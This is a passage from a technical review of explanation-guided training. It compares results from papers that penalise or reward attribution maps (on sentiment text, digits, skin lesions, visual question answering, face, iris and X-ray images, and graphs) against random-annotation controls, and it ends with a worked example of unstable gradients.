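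Smoothing the model by regularising its weights affects every input, so the model also responds less sharply to real signs of disease. Ghitu and colleagues instead penalise only the marked features, using the steepest slope in a neighbourhood of each training image. In the invented model, a neighbourhood that reached from $s=0$ to $s=0.5$ would include the slope of 1.5. Heo and colleagues drop the explanation from the main part of their method and train the network on altered versions of the marked region.

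### Guiding attention in a sentiment classifier

Training can satisfy the explanation loss by flattening slopes or, in a network with many layers, by changing only the layer that the explanation describes. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested for the second with text classifiers. They trained a language model, BigBird-RoBERTa-base, to tell positive from negative sentences in SST-2, a collection of film reviews. The human rationales, which they derived with a heuristic, mark the words that justify each label. The explanation loss was the average absolute difference between the attribution and the rationale.

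They compared local attribution, which uses a single layer, with global attribution, which uses all or most of the network. Their local attribution was the attention in the top layer. They also guided training with two global methods: attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers, and input × gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient. They used other global methods only for checking, because those need too much time and memory for training. The most useful of these is DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the layers and, in one version, through the final classification step.

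Each result averages 15 training runs with different random seeds. The table gives plausibility on SST-2, measured by how well an attribution ranks the rationale words above the others. A perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one about 50. DecompX here includes the classification step. The last two columns give F1, a measure of classification accuracy that weights both classes equally, on SST-2 and on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses that were not used in training.

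| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | DecompX | F1, SST-2 | F1, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Joint loss, attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 95.1 |
| Joint loss, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 |
| Joint loss, input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 58.0 | 94.1 | 94.7 |
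| Hard bound, attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| Hard bound, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 92.4 |
| Hard bound, input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 61.3 | 91.6 | 89.0 |

The joint loss is the usual weighted sum of prediction loss and explanation loss. When it guided top-layer attention, the plausibility of that attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6, but the plausibility of the DecompX explanation did not change. Someone who checked only the attention would conclude that the classifier had learned to use the right words.

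This is possible because the lower layers have already mixed information from other words into the vector at each word's position. The top layer can attend to the position of "wonderful" and still pick up information from elsewhere in the sentence. Ferreira and colleagues measured attention layer by layer and found that the guidance had raised plausibility only in the top layer.

DecompX is also an explanation method, so its flat score could mean that it fails to detect changes in the network. But its score rose to 76.9 under other training conditions, so it can respond to changes. The score from ALTI, another global method, rose a little under attention guidance, from 59.0 to 64.5. ALTI combines information from all the layers, including the one that training had changed, so its score could rise a little without any change further down.

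Classification outside SST-2 also improved slightly. On a separate set of long film reviews, average F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1 with attention guidance, and the spread between runs narrowed from 4.4 to 2.4 points. Most of the gain came from having fewer bad runs. The held-out attributions show no sign that better use of the rationale words explains the improvement. Across individual runs, plausibility did not predict how well a classifier did on the other datasets.

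### Global attributions and a hard bound

A loss on global attributions should be harder to satisfy superficially, because more of the network contributes to them. But training with the joint loss barely changed these attributions, and rollout's plausibility rose only from 27.9 to 28.7. This was because training hardly reduced the explanation loss, which stayed at 0.064, while a network trained on the explanation loss alone could reach 0.032. The researchers had chosen their settings by classification performance, which favoured leaving the explanation loss high.

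They therefore replaced the weighted sum with a hard bound:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{pred}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{exp}}(\theta)\le b.$$

The bound $b$ on the explanation loss is set close to the lowest value that a network could reach if it ignored the labels. During training, the weight on this loss adjusts to enforce the bound.

Training with rollout as the guided method raised plausibility, as intended, for all the attribution methods in the table and in every layer of the network. But F1 fell by about three points on SST-2 and by between one and three on each of the other datasets. With input × gradient as the guided method, the drops in F1 were larger and less predictable. On the long film reviews, F1 fell from 91.0 to 75.8, with a spread of 15 points between runs.

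Applying the bound to attention did not help. The plausibility of top-layer attention rose further, to 87.6, while the DecompX score slipped to 57.6. When a model can satisfy a limit on its explanation superficially, a stricter limit only makes the explanation look better. Choosing a method that counts as global is not enough either, since applying the bound to input × gradient moved the DecompX score by less than three points.

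The fall in F1 is harder to interpret than the other results. Ferreira and colleagues found a clear trade-off: as they raised the explanation weight from 0 to 100, the explanation loss fell and the prediction loss rose, with a larger rise for rollout than for attention. F1 may have fallen because the rationales leave out words that a classifier needs. The bound was also close to the strictest possible, and a looser one might lower F1 less. SST-2 has no planted shortcut, and its rationales require the classifier to use only certain words, which is a much stronger constraint than ignoring a particular tag. The experiment therefore shows that guiding attention does little to change which words a classifier uses, but not that removing a known shortcut through a global attribution has to reduce accuracy. It also covers only one task and one pretrained model.

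### Digits: a clean explanation and a disputed one

On DecoyMNIST the shortcut is known, and there the gradient penalty seems to do its job. In their typology, Friedrich and colleagues compared methods by their accuracy on the shifted test and by a wrong-reason score, which measures how much of the marked region an explanation highlights:

$$\text{WR} = \frac{\text{sum}\big(b_\alpha(\text{norm}^{+}(\text{expl}_\theta(X)))\circ M\big)}{\text{sum}(M)}.$$

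The function $\text{norm}^{+}$ sets negative attributions to zero and rescales the rest to between 0 and 1. Then $b_\alpha$ sets every value above the average attribution in the test set, $\alpha$, to 1 and all others to 0. Multiplying by the mask $M$ keeps only the marked pixels. A score of 100% means the explanation highlights the whole square.

The scores for integrated gradients come from a follow-up paper, *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023), where XIL stands for explanatory interactive learning. Both papers use "IG" for input gradients, but it usually means integrated gradients in the literature, so a reader can easily mistake the guided method's score for that of a held-out method. All figures are percentages, and each column after the first is for a network trained with a penalty on one explanation method.

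| DecoyMNIST | No correction | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-reason score, input gradients | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 2.0 |
| Wrong-reason score, Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 15.2 |
| Wrong-reason score, integrated gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
| Wrong-reason score, LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 37.7 |
| Accuracy on the shifted test | 78.9 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 99.1 |

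Penalising input gradients reduces the input-gradient score to zero, but LIME still highlights about a third of the square. In the follow-up, Friedrich and colleagues take scores like this as a sign that the model still relies on the square. Because LIME hides whole parts of the image, it can detect reliance that a gradient misses when the model's response is flat at the training images. Accuracy can also miss this reliance, since a network could give the square a little weight without ever changing its answer.

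The other possibility is that LIME is unfaithful in this case, and the evidence favours it. The corrected network scores 98.8% on the shifted test, the same accuracy the network reaches when it trains on digits without squares. If the square still influenced many predictions, its random shades would lower that accuracy. The score for integrated gradients, the method that would expose a staircase response, also fell to zero, although training did not optimise them. This agrees with the accuracy result, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because integrated gradients are closely related to input gradients and the wrong-reason score ignores negative attributions.

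The scoring is another reason to doubt LIME. LIME assigns one value to a whole patch of the image, and the scoring counts any value above the threshold as fully active, however small the patch's effect on the prediction, so a score of 32.1 does not mean that a third of the decision depends on the square. There is also no comparison with LIME's score for a network that never saw an informative square. If that score were also around 30, the remaining highlight would be noise.

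A harder version with pictures of clothing shows that low accuracy can be equally misleading, because it can have causes other than a shortcut. Without correction, the network scored 58.3% on the shifted test, compared with 89.1% for one trained without squares. A penalty on Grad-CAM cut Grad-CAM's wrong-reason score from 34.8 to 4.6, but accuracy recovered only to 78.6%. Training accuracy also fell, from 99.5% to 90.2%. The gap between training and shifted accuracy was therefore 11.6 points, compared with 41.2 for the uncorrected network and 9.6 for the one trained without squares. The penalty seems to have removed most of the shortcut but also made the clothes harder to learn.

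### Patches, backgrounds and colour casts

Dembinsky and colleagues tested shortcuts that are less convenient than a gray square. They pasted items of clothing onto photographs and made one of three cues match the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images: a coloured patch in the corner, the kind of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. One explanation loss penalised any input gradient outside the item, and another rewarded gradient maps that matched the item's outline.

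These losses increased the share of the attribution on the item by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on the shifted test rose by at most 1.6 points on average. The researchers picked the penalty weight that gave the best shifted accuracy, so a poor choice of weight does not explain the small gain. Small weights were enough to change the explanations, and larger ones added little.

They also checked six explanation methods on the trained networks. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all improved in similar ways. The gains were weaker and less consistent for LIME, occlusion and SHAP. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time, while SHAP estimates a patch's contribution by hiding many combinations of patches. All three methods measure how the network's output changes when part of the image is hidden, so their smaller gains suggest that training changed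 the gradients more than it changed the decisions. Dembinsky and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

The colour cast also allows a simpler way around the loss, because it covers the item as well as the background. A network can keep all of its attribution on the item and still read the class from the item's colour. No explanation method would reveal this, because those pixels are inside the mask. The strongest corrections worked best in the patch and background settings, where the shortcut is outside the mask, although the strongest one did not constrain explanations at all and instead trained on images with everything but the item removed.

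### Skin lesions

Results on real medical images are less clear. ISIC19 contains photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Some show coloured patches next to the lesion, and these occur with benign cases. In the typology, a penalty on Grad-CAM reduced Grad-CAM's wrong-reason score for the patches from 35.2 to 0.9, input gradients' score from 33.2 to 11.9, and LIME's from 63.6 to 34.7. Accuracy stayed at 88.4%. A penalty on input gradients halved their own score, to 16.6, and accuracy fell to 88.1%.

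Friedrich and colleagues see this as evidence that the training is useful even when accuracy doesn't rise, since the explanations improve. That would be reassuring only if the explanations were known to be faithful. The accuracy figure isn't good evidence that the training failed either, because the researchers removed all images with patches from the test set, and patches are the cue the network may have been relying on. A network that calls every patched lesion benign could still score well. A better test would be to add patches to images of malignant lesions and check whether the diagnosis changed.

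The images contain other shortcuts. After training penalised reliance on the patches, a Grad-CAM map highlighted the dark corners in some of the photographs, and nobody had marked those corners. A network that swaps patches for corners satisfies the loss but still relies on a shortcut. In this case the map at least showed the new shortcut, so a person could mark it in the next round.

On skin-lesion images, Ghitu and colleagues instead measured accuracy on whichever predefined group of images the model handles worst. The plain gradient penalty raised this accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0%, so it did change the predictions. But average accuracy over groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. The explanation loss fell partly because smoothing had made the network less sensitive to the marked and unmarked regions alike. The researchers conclude that the network learned poorly from every part of the image.

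### Penalising several explanation methods at once

If each explanation method leaves its own gap, a natural repair is to penalise several together. Friedrich and colleagues added one explanation loss per method to the prediction loss:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, L_{\text{exp}}^{(i)}.$$

The table compares the combinations with the input-gradient penalty alone. The wrong-reason scores are for DecoyMNIST, and the last two columns give shifted accuracy on digits and on clothing.

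| Penalised methods | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients only | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Input gradients and Grad-CAM | 0.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 29.6 | 98.1 | 86.9 |
| Input gradients and influence functions | 0.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 98.9 | 89.5 |
| All three | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 98.3 | 88.4 |

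Grad-CAM improves most when it is among the penalised methods. LIME is never penalised, and its score falls by only about four points even with three penalties. Accuracy stays level or drops slightly, and on clothing it is a point lower with all three penalties than with the single one. The input-gradient penalty had already restored accuracy in full, so the extra losses had no shortcut behaviour left to correct. The experiment therefore shows that the explanations can agree better with the mask, but not whether several losses would stop a model from keeping its shortcut when one loss had failed to. Testing that would require a case where a single penalty produces a clean explanation but accuracy on shifted data is still poor.

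The extra computation is considerable. Influence functions require second derivatives, and Friedrich and colleagues had to cap their loss to stop the gradients from growing out of control. Each added loss also brings another weight to tune.

Combined losses can also interfere with each other. Dembinsky and colleagues combined their two explanation losses with two losses that alter the training images. The combination helped with some of the patch shortcuts but did not reliably keep the gains of its best component. In one case, with a patch that matched the class 95% of the time, accuracy improved, the network relied less on the patch, and the heatmaps moved strongly to the item. The researchers then tested the explanations by altering pixels in order of attribution to see how soon the prediction changed. By this test, the explanations were less faithful than before the correction. They think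 the explanations had moved further towards the item than the network's decisions had, so a partial correction looked complete.

### Combining "ignore this" with "use this"

The penalties described so far train the network to ignore certain parts of the input. HINT, one of the methods in the typology, instead rewards it for Grad-CAM maps that cover the right region. A network can meet either objective without meeting the other. It may ignore the square but use another shortcut, or attend to the digit while also using the square.

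HINT on its own was unreliable. On clothing, accuracy on the shifted test data stayed at 58.2%, the same as with no correction. On digits, it rose from 78.9% to 96.6%, but Grad-CAM's wrong-reason score also rose, from 38.7 to 46.8. Grad-CAM, the method being guided, therefore showed more attention to the square even though the network had largely stopped depending on it, so explanations can obscure improvements as well as faults.

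Adding HINT to a penalty on the same Grad-CAM maps produced cleaner explanations from methods not used in training. On digits, the wrong-reason score fell from 11.9 with the penalty alone to 1.0 for input gradients, from 21.0 to 8.5 for integrated gradients, and only from 33.3 to 30.1 for LIME. But accuracy on shifted data fell from 97.4% to 94.6%. Combining HINT with the input-gradient penalty lowered the LIME score to 27.4, but accuracy on digits was 94.4%, lower than with either method alone.

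On clothing, that same combination reached 89.4%, exactly what the input-gradient penalty achieves without HINT. The reward also requires a second annotation, an outline of the relevant region. In these experiments, adding the reward produced better-looking heatmaps but no better predictions. HINT might still help on images like the skin lesions, where several unmarked shortcuts compete. The only evidence for this so far is a heatmap from the HINT-trained network that followed the lesion more closely, as accuracy on that test was 87.7%, slightly below the uncorrected network.

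## How much of the gain comes from the human annotations

An explanation loss could raise accuracy on a shifted test even if the human annotations were meaningless, so a gain alone doesn't show that the annotations helped. A penalty on gradients can make a network respond more smoothly to the whole input, which could itself improve accuracy on shifted data. Any extra loss term also competes with the label loss, so the network fits the training data, including the shortcut, less closely, and this could have the same effect.

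Researchers can test this by training another model with the same explanation loss but random annotations. If $A$ is accuracy on the shifted test, then

$$A_{\text{human}} - A_{\text{none}} = \big(A_{\text{human}} - A_{\text{random}}\big) + \big(A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{none}}\big).$$

The difference in performance between a model trained on human annotations and one trained on random annotations measures how much the content of the human annotations adds. To measure the effect of the penalty itself, the model trained on random annotations can be compared with one trained without the explanation loss. A harsher control inverts the annotations, so that the regions people considered important count as unimportant and vice versa. If the model learns from the annotations, inverting them should make it perform worse.

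### Random and inverted cues in visual question answering

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran both controls on visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers questions about images. Models often learn the usual answer to each type of question and make little use of the image. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this shortcut because its training and test questions have different mixes of answers. For yes/no questions, "no" is more common in training and "yes" in the test.

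They examined two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a network to rely on the right parts of the image. Both start from the sensitivity of an answer $a$ to an image region $v_i$:

$$S(a, v_i) = \sum_d \frac{\partial P(a \mid I, Q)}{\partial v_{i,d}},$$

where $P(a \mid I,Q)$ is the model's probability for the answer given image $I$ and question $Q$, and $v_{i,d}$ are the numbers that describe the region. HINT ranks the regions by their sensitivity for the correct answer and penalises any pair that is in a different order from the human importance scores. (The typology's version of HINT uses Grad-CAM maps instead.) SCR, short for self-critical reasoning, penalises the network if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. It also penalises wrong answers that are more sensitive than the correct answer to that answer's most influential region.

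The human cues were attention maps for HINT and written explanations for SCR. The attention maps covered only 9% of the data, so the researchers fine-tuned a network they had already trained on the examples with cues. For the random controls, they gave each region a random score between 0 and 1 and either kept it fixed or redrew it on every pass through the data. The inverted cues were 1 minus the human score. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in percent. VQAv2 is a related dataset with the same mix of answers in training and testing.

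| Cues | HINT, VQA-CPv2 | SCR, VQA-CPv2 | HINT, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 |

Training with HINT on human cues raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8.1 points, and training on random cues raised it by 8.0. The differences between the kinds of cue were not statistically significant. The models also tended to improve on the same questions. The HINT models trained on human cues and on fixed random cues were both right or both wrong on 90.9% of the test questions, compared with 83.6% for the human-cue model and the baseline.

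### Why meaningless cues helped

Shrestha and colleagues think the losses work as regularisation, making the network fit the training data less well so that it partly forgets which answers are common. With human cues, HINT lowered accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 training data from 84.0% to 73.9%. Forgetting helps when the test has a different mix of answers from the training data and hurts when the mix is the same, which fits the fall on VQAv2. A network that had learned to use the right part of the image should have done well in both cases.

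The results by question type support this account. HINT raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but only from 12.0% to 13.8% on questions with numerical answers, which depend heavily on finding and counting objects. Accuracy on all other questions rose from 47.2% to 47.5%. Based on these figures, yes/no questions make up about a third of the test and account for roughly 95% of the gain.

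To test the idea more directly, the researchers replaced the explanation loss with a penalty that uses no cues at all:

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, y) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0).$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no targets. The first term trains the answer probabilities $P$ towards the correct answers $y$, and the second pushes every probability towards zero, including those of correct answers. Fine-tuning on a fixed 1% of the training examples gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CPv2, compared with 48.2% for fine-tuning on all of them.

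This could weaken a habitual answer. If $p$ is the probability of an answer and $z$ is the raw score behind it, the penalty on that answer is $-\log(1-p)$, whose derivative with respect to $z$ is $p$. A habitual "no" with a probability of 0.8 is therefore pushed down four times as strongly as a "yes" with 0.2. This shrinks the lead of "no", so weaker evidence can overturn it. If training continued until the network fitted the combined loss exactly, with $\lambda=1$, every probability would be half of what it would be without the penalty, and their order would not change. The gain therefore probably depends on stopping before that point.

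Quintin, who reviews papers on the Alignment Forum, suggests instead that random cues limit the size of the input gradients, which makes the model's behaviour smoother. Smoothing may contribute, but the penalty towards zero gives the same gain without using input gradients, so it isn't needed to explain the result on this dataset.

Human cues had some effect on the explanations. The rank correlation between the network's sensitivities and the human scores was 0.01 for the baseline, 0.05 with fixed random cues and 0.10 with human cues. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region the network was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant regions according to the human cues. Only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's met this standard, although the models trained on random or inverted cues did worse. The standard measures plausibility,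 so a low share does not prove that the network ignored the right region.

These results show that networks trained with HINT and SCR learned very little from the content of the cues, but they don't show that the cues were useless. The cues only ranked regions of the image, so a network could rank the regions perfectly and still rely on the shortcut, which lay in the question. On VQAv2, where forgetting brings no benefit, HINT lost 3.1 points of accuracy with human cues and about 5 with random ones. For VisFIS, a later method for the same task, Quintin reports that human annotations helped more than random ones.

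Random text explanations can also help. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), fine-tuning a language model on most kinds of randomised explanation gave better classification than fine-tuning without explanations. Explanations made of random dictionary words gave little benefit, and on several datasets the results were no better, or slightly worse, than without explanations. The paper suggests that the random words act as noise that regularises the model.

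### Wrong and incomplete masks on DecoyMNIST

In DecoyMNIST, the shortcut is a square in the image, so a mask can cover it. Friedrich and colleagues compared correct masks with three kinds of faulty ones. An arbitrary mask marks a 5×3-pixel rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, away from the digit and the square. An empty mask marks nothing, and an incomplete mask marks half of the correct region. Arbitrary and empty masks contain no useful information, so they should leave accuracy unchanged.

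The table gives the change in shifted accuracy, in percentage points, from the uncorrected network's 78.9%. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five runs.

| Method | Arbitrary mask | Empty mask | Incomplete mask | Correct mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | +3.3 ± 6.4 | +1.0 | +19.6 | +19.9 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | −4.2 ± 6.1 | +1.8 | +9.5 | +18.5 |
| Influence-function penalty (RBR) | −22.1 ± 39.6 | +1.5 | +17.2 | +20.2 |
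| Contextual-decomposition penalty (CDEP) | +17.8 ± 1.7 | +3.5 | +17.9 | +18.2 |
| HINT | +4.1 ± 9.0 | −0.4 | +17.7 | +17.7 |
| Altered training copies | +0.3 ± 3.0 | +0.2 | +6.7 | +20.0 |

For the input-gradient penalty, the location of the mask clearly matters. Correct masks added 19.9 points, while arbitrary masks added only 3.3, a gain well within the variation between runs. So the finding from visual question answering does not hold for all explanation losses.

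CDEP fails the test because it gained almost as much from arbitrary masks as from correct ones. Its good result with correct masks is therefore not evidence that it used them. The method splits the network's output into the contributions of the marked region and of everything else, and penalises the former. On the version with clothing, it gained 12.2 points with arbitrary masks and 18.4 with correct ones. The gain from empty masks was smaller than the variation between runs, so CDEP apparently needs some region to penalise, but the choice of region matters little. This may be because a convolutional network uses the same filters at every position, so penalising one patch can change how the network responds to others.

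RBR, by contrast, had the largest gain with correct masks but lost 22.1 points on average with arbitrary ones, and 37.3 on clothing. Friedrich and colleagues presume that training collapsed and left the network guessing at random. The very large standard deviation suggests that this happened in only some runs. An annotator who marks the wrong place could therefore ruin a model trained with RBR, whereas the same mistake with the input-gradient penalty would mostly waste the annotation.

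Incomplete masks worked nearly as well as correct ones for four of the six methods, although the network could still have used the shade of the unmarked half of the square. Shared filters may help here too. Training on altered copies helped much less, because each copy still contained half of the square. Rough masks can therefore be good enough, depending on how the method uses them.

These figures are a best case in one respect, because the researchers chose the penalty weights by accuracy on the shifted test, which someone correcting an unknown shortcut would not have. Results can also be erratic. On clothing, HINT gained 21 points from incomplete outlines and nothing from correct ones.

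### Human attention maps for faces, irises and X-rays

The best evidence that real human annotations can help comes from CYBORG, a training method for recognising computer-generated faces (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2021). In the study, 363 people viewed pairs of photographs, one real and one synthetic, then picked one and highlighted the regions that supported their choice. The training set consisted of the 1,821 images with annotations from correct decisions. The annotators were not experts, and their median accuracy was 69.2%.

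CYBORG compares the averaged human map for each image with the network's class activation map:

$$s^{\text{model}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n^{(c)} f_n.$$

Here $f_n$ is the $n$-th of $N$ feature maps in the last convolutional layer, and $w_n^{(c)}$ is its weight for the predicted class $c$. Computing this map requires no extra gradients, so it is cheap enough to repeat for every batch. The loss for one image is

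$$L = (1-\alpha)\, L_s\big(s^{\text{human}}, s^{\text{model}}\big) - \alpha \log p(y),$$

where $L_s$ measures the difference between the two maps, $p(y)$ is the probability of the correct class, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The original version used squared differences and $\alpha=0.5$.

*Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to fake irises and chest X-rays. For the irises, 150 non-experts marked the regions they based their decisions on, and training used 765 annotated images. For the 1,988 training X-rays, the saliency maps came from tracking radiologists' eyes as they wrote their reports, so the annotation took no extra work.

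The original paper had no control with random maps, but the 2024 paper added several controls. One replaced the human maps with random noise, one inverted them, and one used a blob at the centre of every image. The 2024 paper also tested automatic outlines of the face, iris or chest. For faces, it also tested finer masks of features such as the eyes, nose and mouth, which the researchers chose after seeing where people tended to mark. The table shows AUROC (0.5 is chance) averaged over three types of network, each trained ten times.

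| Map in the explanation loss | Faces | Irises | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 0.881 | 0.735 |
| Random noise | 0.611 | 0.888 | 0.716 |
| Inverted human map | 0.559 | 0.825 | 0.498 |
| Central blob | 0.729 | 0.863 | 0.734 |
| Automatic outline | 0.587 | 0.897 | 0.741 |
| Fine facial features | 0.661 | – | – |
| Human map | 0.696 | 0.922 | 0.757 |

On irises, human maps raised the score by 0.041, and random noise accounts for only 0.007 of that. On X-rays, human maps raised the score by 0.022, while noise lowered it. Inverted maps lowered the score on both tasks, and on X-rays they reduced it to chance. This is what one would expect if the network had learned from the content of the maps, and the opposite of what happened in visual question answering. However, the X-ray gain is small, and the training and test images came from the same database, so it is stronger evidence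 that the maps improved diagnosis from limited data than that they removed a shortcut.

The largest gain, on faces, is the least convincing. Random noise produced almost half of it, and with one type of network, Inception, noise scored 0.675 compared with 0.704 for human maps. Inverted maps also did better than no maps on faces with two of the three networks, although Boyd and colleagues write that they did worse in every task. The human-map scores in the table also benefit from tuning, since they use the best loss and $\alpha$ for each task and network. With one setting for all tasks and networks, human maps averaged only 0.621 on faces, though they kept most of their advantage on irises (0.911) and X-rays (0.752).

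The central blob outperformed human maps on faces with all three networks. The photographs were aligned and cropped so that the features were always in the middle, so training the networks to focus there was enough. The blob did not work for irises or X-rays, where the location of the evidence varies.

Neither paper tested shuffling the human maps between images, which would preserve where people generally look but remove information about the individual image. So it is unclear how much of the gain on irises and X-rays requires marking each image separately. The automatic outlines are only a partial substitute. Without any annotation, they achieved about 40% of the gain from human maps on irises and 30% on X-rays.

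Boyd and colleagues also measured how many labelled images ordinary training would need to match training with the human maps. It needed 2.4 to 2.6 times as many for irises and 5.3 to 6.1 times as many for X-rays. For faces, ten times as many were not enough. The test faces came from several generators, most of which had supplied no training images, so more images from the training sources added little information about those generators.

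The per-generator results in the original CYBORG paper illustrate this. With a DenseNet network, human maps raised the score from 0.580 to 0.702 on faces from ProGAN, a generator absent from the training data, while training on seven times as many images raised it only to 0.601. On faces from StyleGAN2, which had supplied some of the training images, the larger dataset scored slightly higher than the human maps, at 0.716 compared with 0.704. Two of the other three standard networks did not follow this pattern, so the evidence is only suggestive.

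### Agreement with radiologists' boxes

Chest X-rays are also the subject of *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, which reports that training on radiologists' boxes improves the "spatial faithfulness" of heatmaps. The measures compare the heatmap with the boxes, so what they capture is plausibility. One of them is the share of the strongest half of the heatmap that falls inside the boxes:

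$$\text{Precision}_{\text{top}} = 1 - L_{\text{exp}}.$$

This measure is therefore one minus the explanation loss. Another measure counts a box as covered if at least 1% of its pixels belong to the strongest half of the map, a threshold that even a very diffuse heatmap can meet.

The researchers trained 224 networks, covering seven diseases, eight losses and four penalty weights. As the weight rose from 0.25 to 1, a larger share of the whole heatmap lay inside the boxes, but a smaller share of its strongest half did. This is odd because training was supposed to increase the second share. The formula may be part of the reason. It turns the heatmap into zeros and ones, which gives training no useful derivative, so the code presumably uses something smoother.

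Median accuracy stayed about the same at all four weights, while mean accuracy declined slightly. In the paper's example, pleural effusion, peak validation accuracy was about 1% lower than with ordinary training. The study had no control with random boxes and no test on shifted data. These results don't establish that the boxes improved the diagnosis, though the heatmaps may have become easier for a radiologist to accept.

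### Choosing which explanations to have corrected

If the content of annotations matters, the choice of examples to annotate may matter too. Friedrich and colleagues selected examples at random on DecoyMNIST and found that a few dozen annotations were enough for the input-gradient penalty, while training on altered copies of examples needed considerably more.

Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, tested whether a program could choose better. A graph neural network classifies data made of nodes and the links between them, and an annotation indicates which nodes are relevant. Their explanation loss is

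$$L_{\text{exp}} = \frac{\sum_j (1-e_j)\, s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2},$$

where $s_j$ is the input gradient for node $j$, and $e_j$ is 1 if the node is relevant and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total closes one of the routes by which a penalty can work without its annotations. If the network halves all its gradients, the numerator and denominator both fall to a quarter and the loss stays the same. Only a shift from irrelevant to relevant nodes reduces it.

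The experiments used two datasets with planted colour shortcuts: ER-color, which has random graphs in two classes, and CPatchMNIST, which has handwritten digits converted into graphs. With annotations for every training graph, average accuracy on ER-color across four types of network rose from 55.3% to 72.6%. Further experiments limited the annotations to under a fifth of the training data and compared four ways of choosing them. The table shows these results as percentages, averaged over the same four networks.

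| Graphs chosen for annotation | ER-color | CPatchMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.9 | 28.0 |
| Least certain prediction | 63.0 | 24.3 |
| Most evenly spread explanation | 58.9 | 28.7 |
| Most concentrated explanation | 59.3 | 28.3 |

The last strategy is based on the idea that networks readily learn simple shortcuts, so a very concentrated explanation may indicate one. On average, it did no better than random choice on ER-color and only 0.3 points better on CPatchMNIST, although Younesian and colleagues call it the most consistently high-performing strategy. For one type of network, random choice was best on both datasets. Results varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations above 20 points in several cases, so five runs are too few to show which strategy is best.

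The experiment used the true relevant nodes as annotations, whatever the explanation showed. A poor explanation could therefore lead the program to choose an unhelpful graph, but it could not mislead the annotator. The researchers leave the effect of unfaithful explanations to future work.

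## What unstable explanations do to training

An explanation loss can push a model in the wrong direction even when the annotations are correct and the explanation is exact. An input gradient gives the exact slope at one point, but the slope may be quite different a tiny distance away, and both slopes may fail to predict the effect of a larger change. This fragility is a separate problem from computing the explanation incorrectly, and from getting a gradient of zero when the model relies fully on a feature.

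### A ripple in the output

Take a model whose output depends on a shortcut feature $s$, such as the shade of a hospital tag on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$f(s) = s + 0.01\sin(1000s), \qquad f'(s) = 1 + 10\cos(1000s).$$

The sine term changes the output by at most 0.01, so the output is practically equal to $s$. But it changes the gradient by up to 10, so the gradient ranges from −9 to 11. It is 11 at $s=0$ and −9 at $s=0.00314$, and these two points are closer together than one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary digital image. Moving from $s=0$ to $s=1$ raises the output by 1.008, whereas extrapolating from those two gradients would predict changes of 11 and −9.

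Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 would give exactly 1.008 for an input of 1, but in practice they average the gradient at a limited number of points. Using the midpoints of 20 equal steps gives −0.56, which has the wrong sign, while using 300 steps gives 1.01.

To see what the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues does here, write the model as $f(s) = ws + a\sin(1000s)$, with $w=1$ and $a=0.01$. The weight $w$ carries nearly all of the reliance on the shortcut. The penalty for one image, and its derivative with respect to $w$, are

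$$g^2 = \big(w + 1000a\cos(1000s)\big)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial g^2}{\partial w} = 2g.$$

Training lowers $w$ when $g$ is positive and raises it when $g$ is negative. If the shades are spread evenly, $g$ is negative for about 47% of images, and training on those images makes the model rely on the shortcut more. The average of $2g$ is 2, so training lowers $w$ on average, as it should, but the standard deviation is about 14. Even a batch of 50 images would raise $w$ roughly one time in six.

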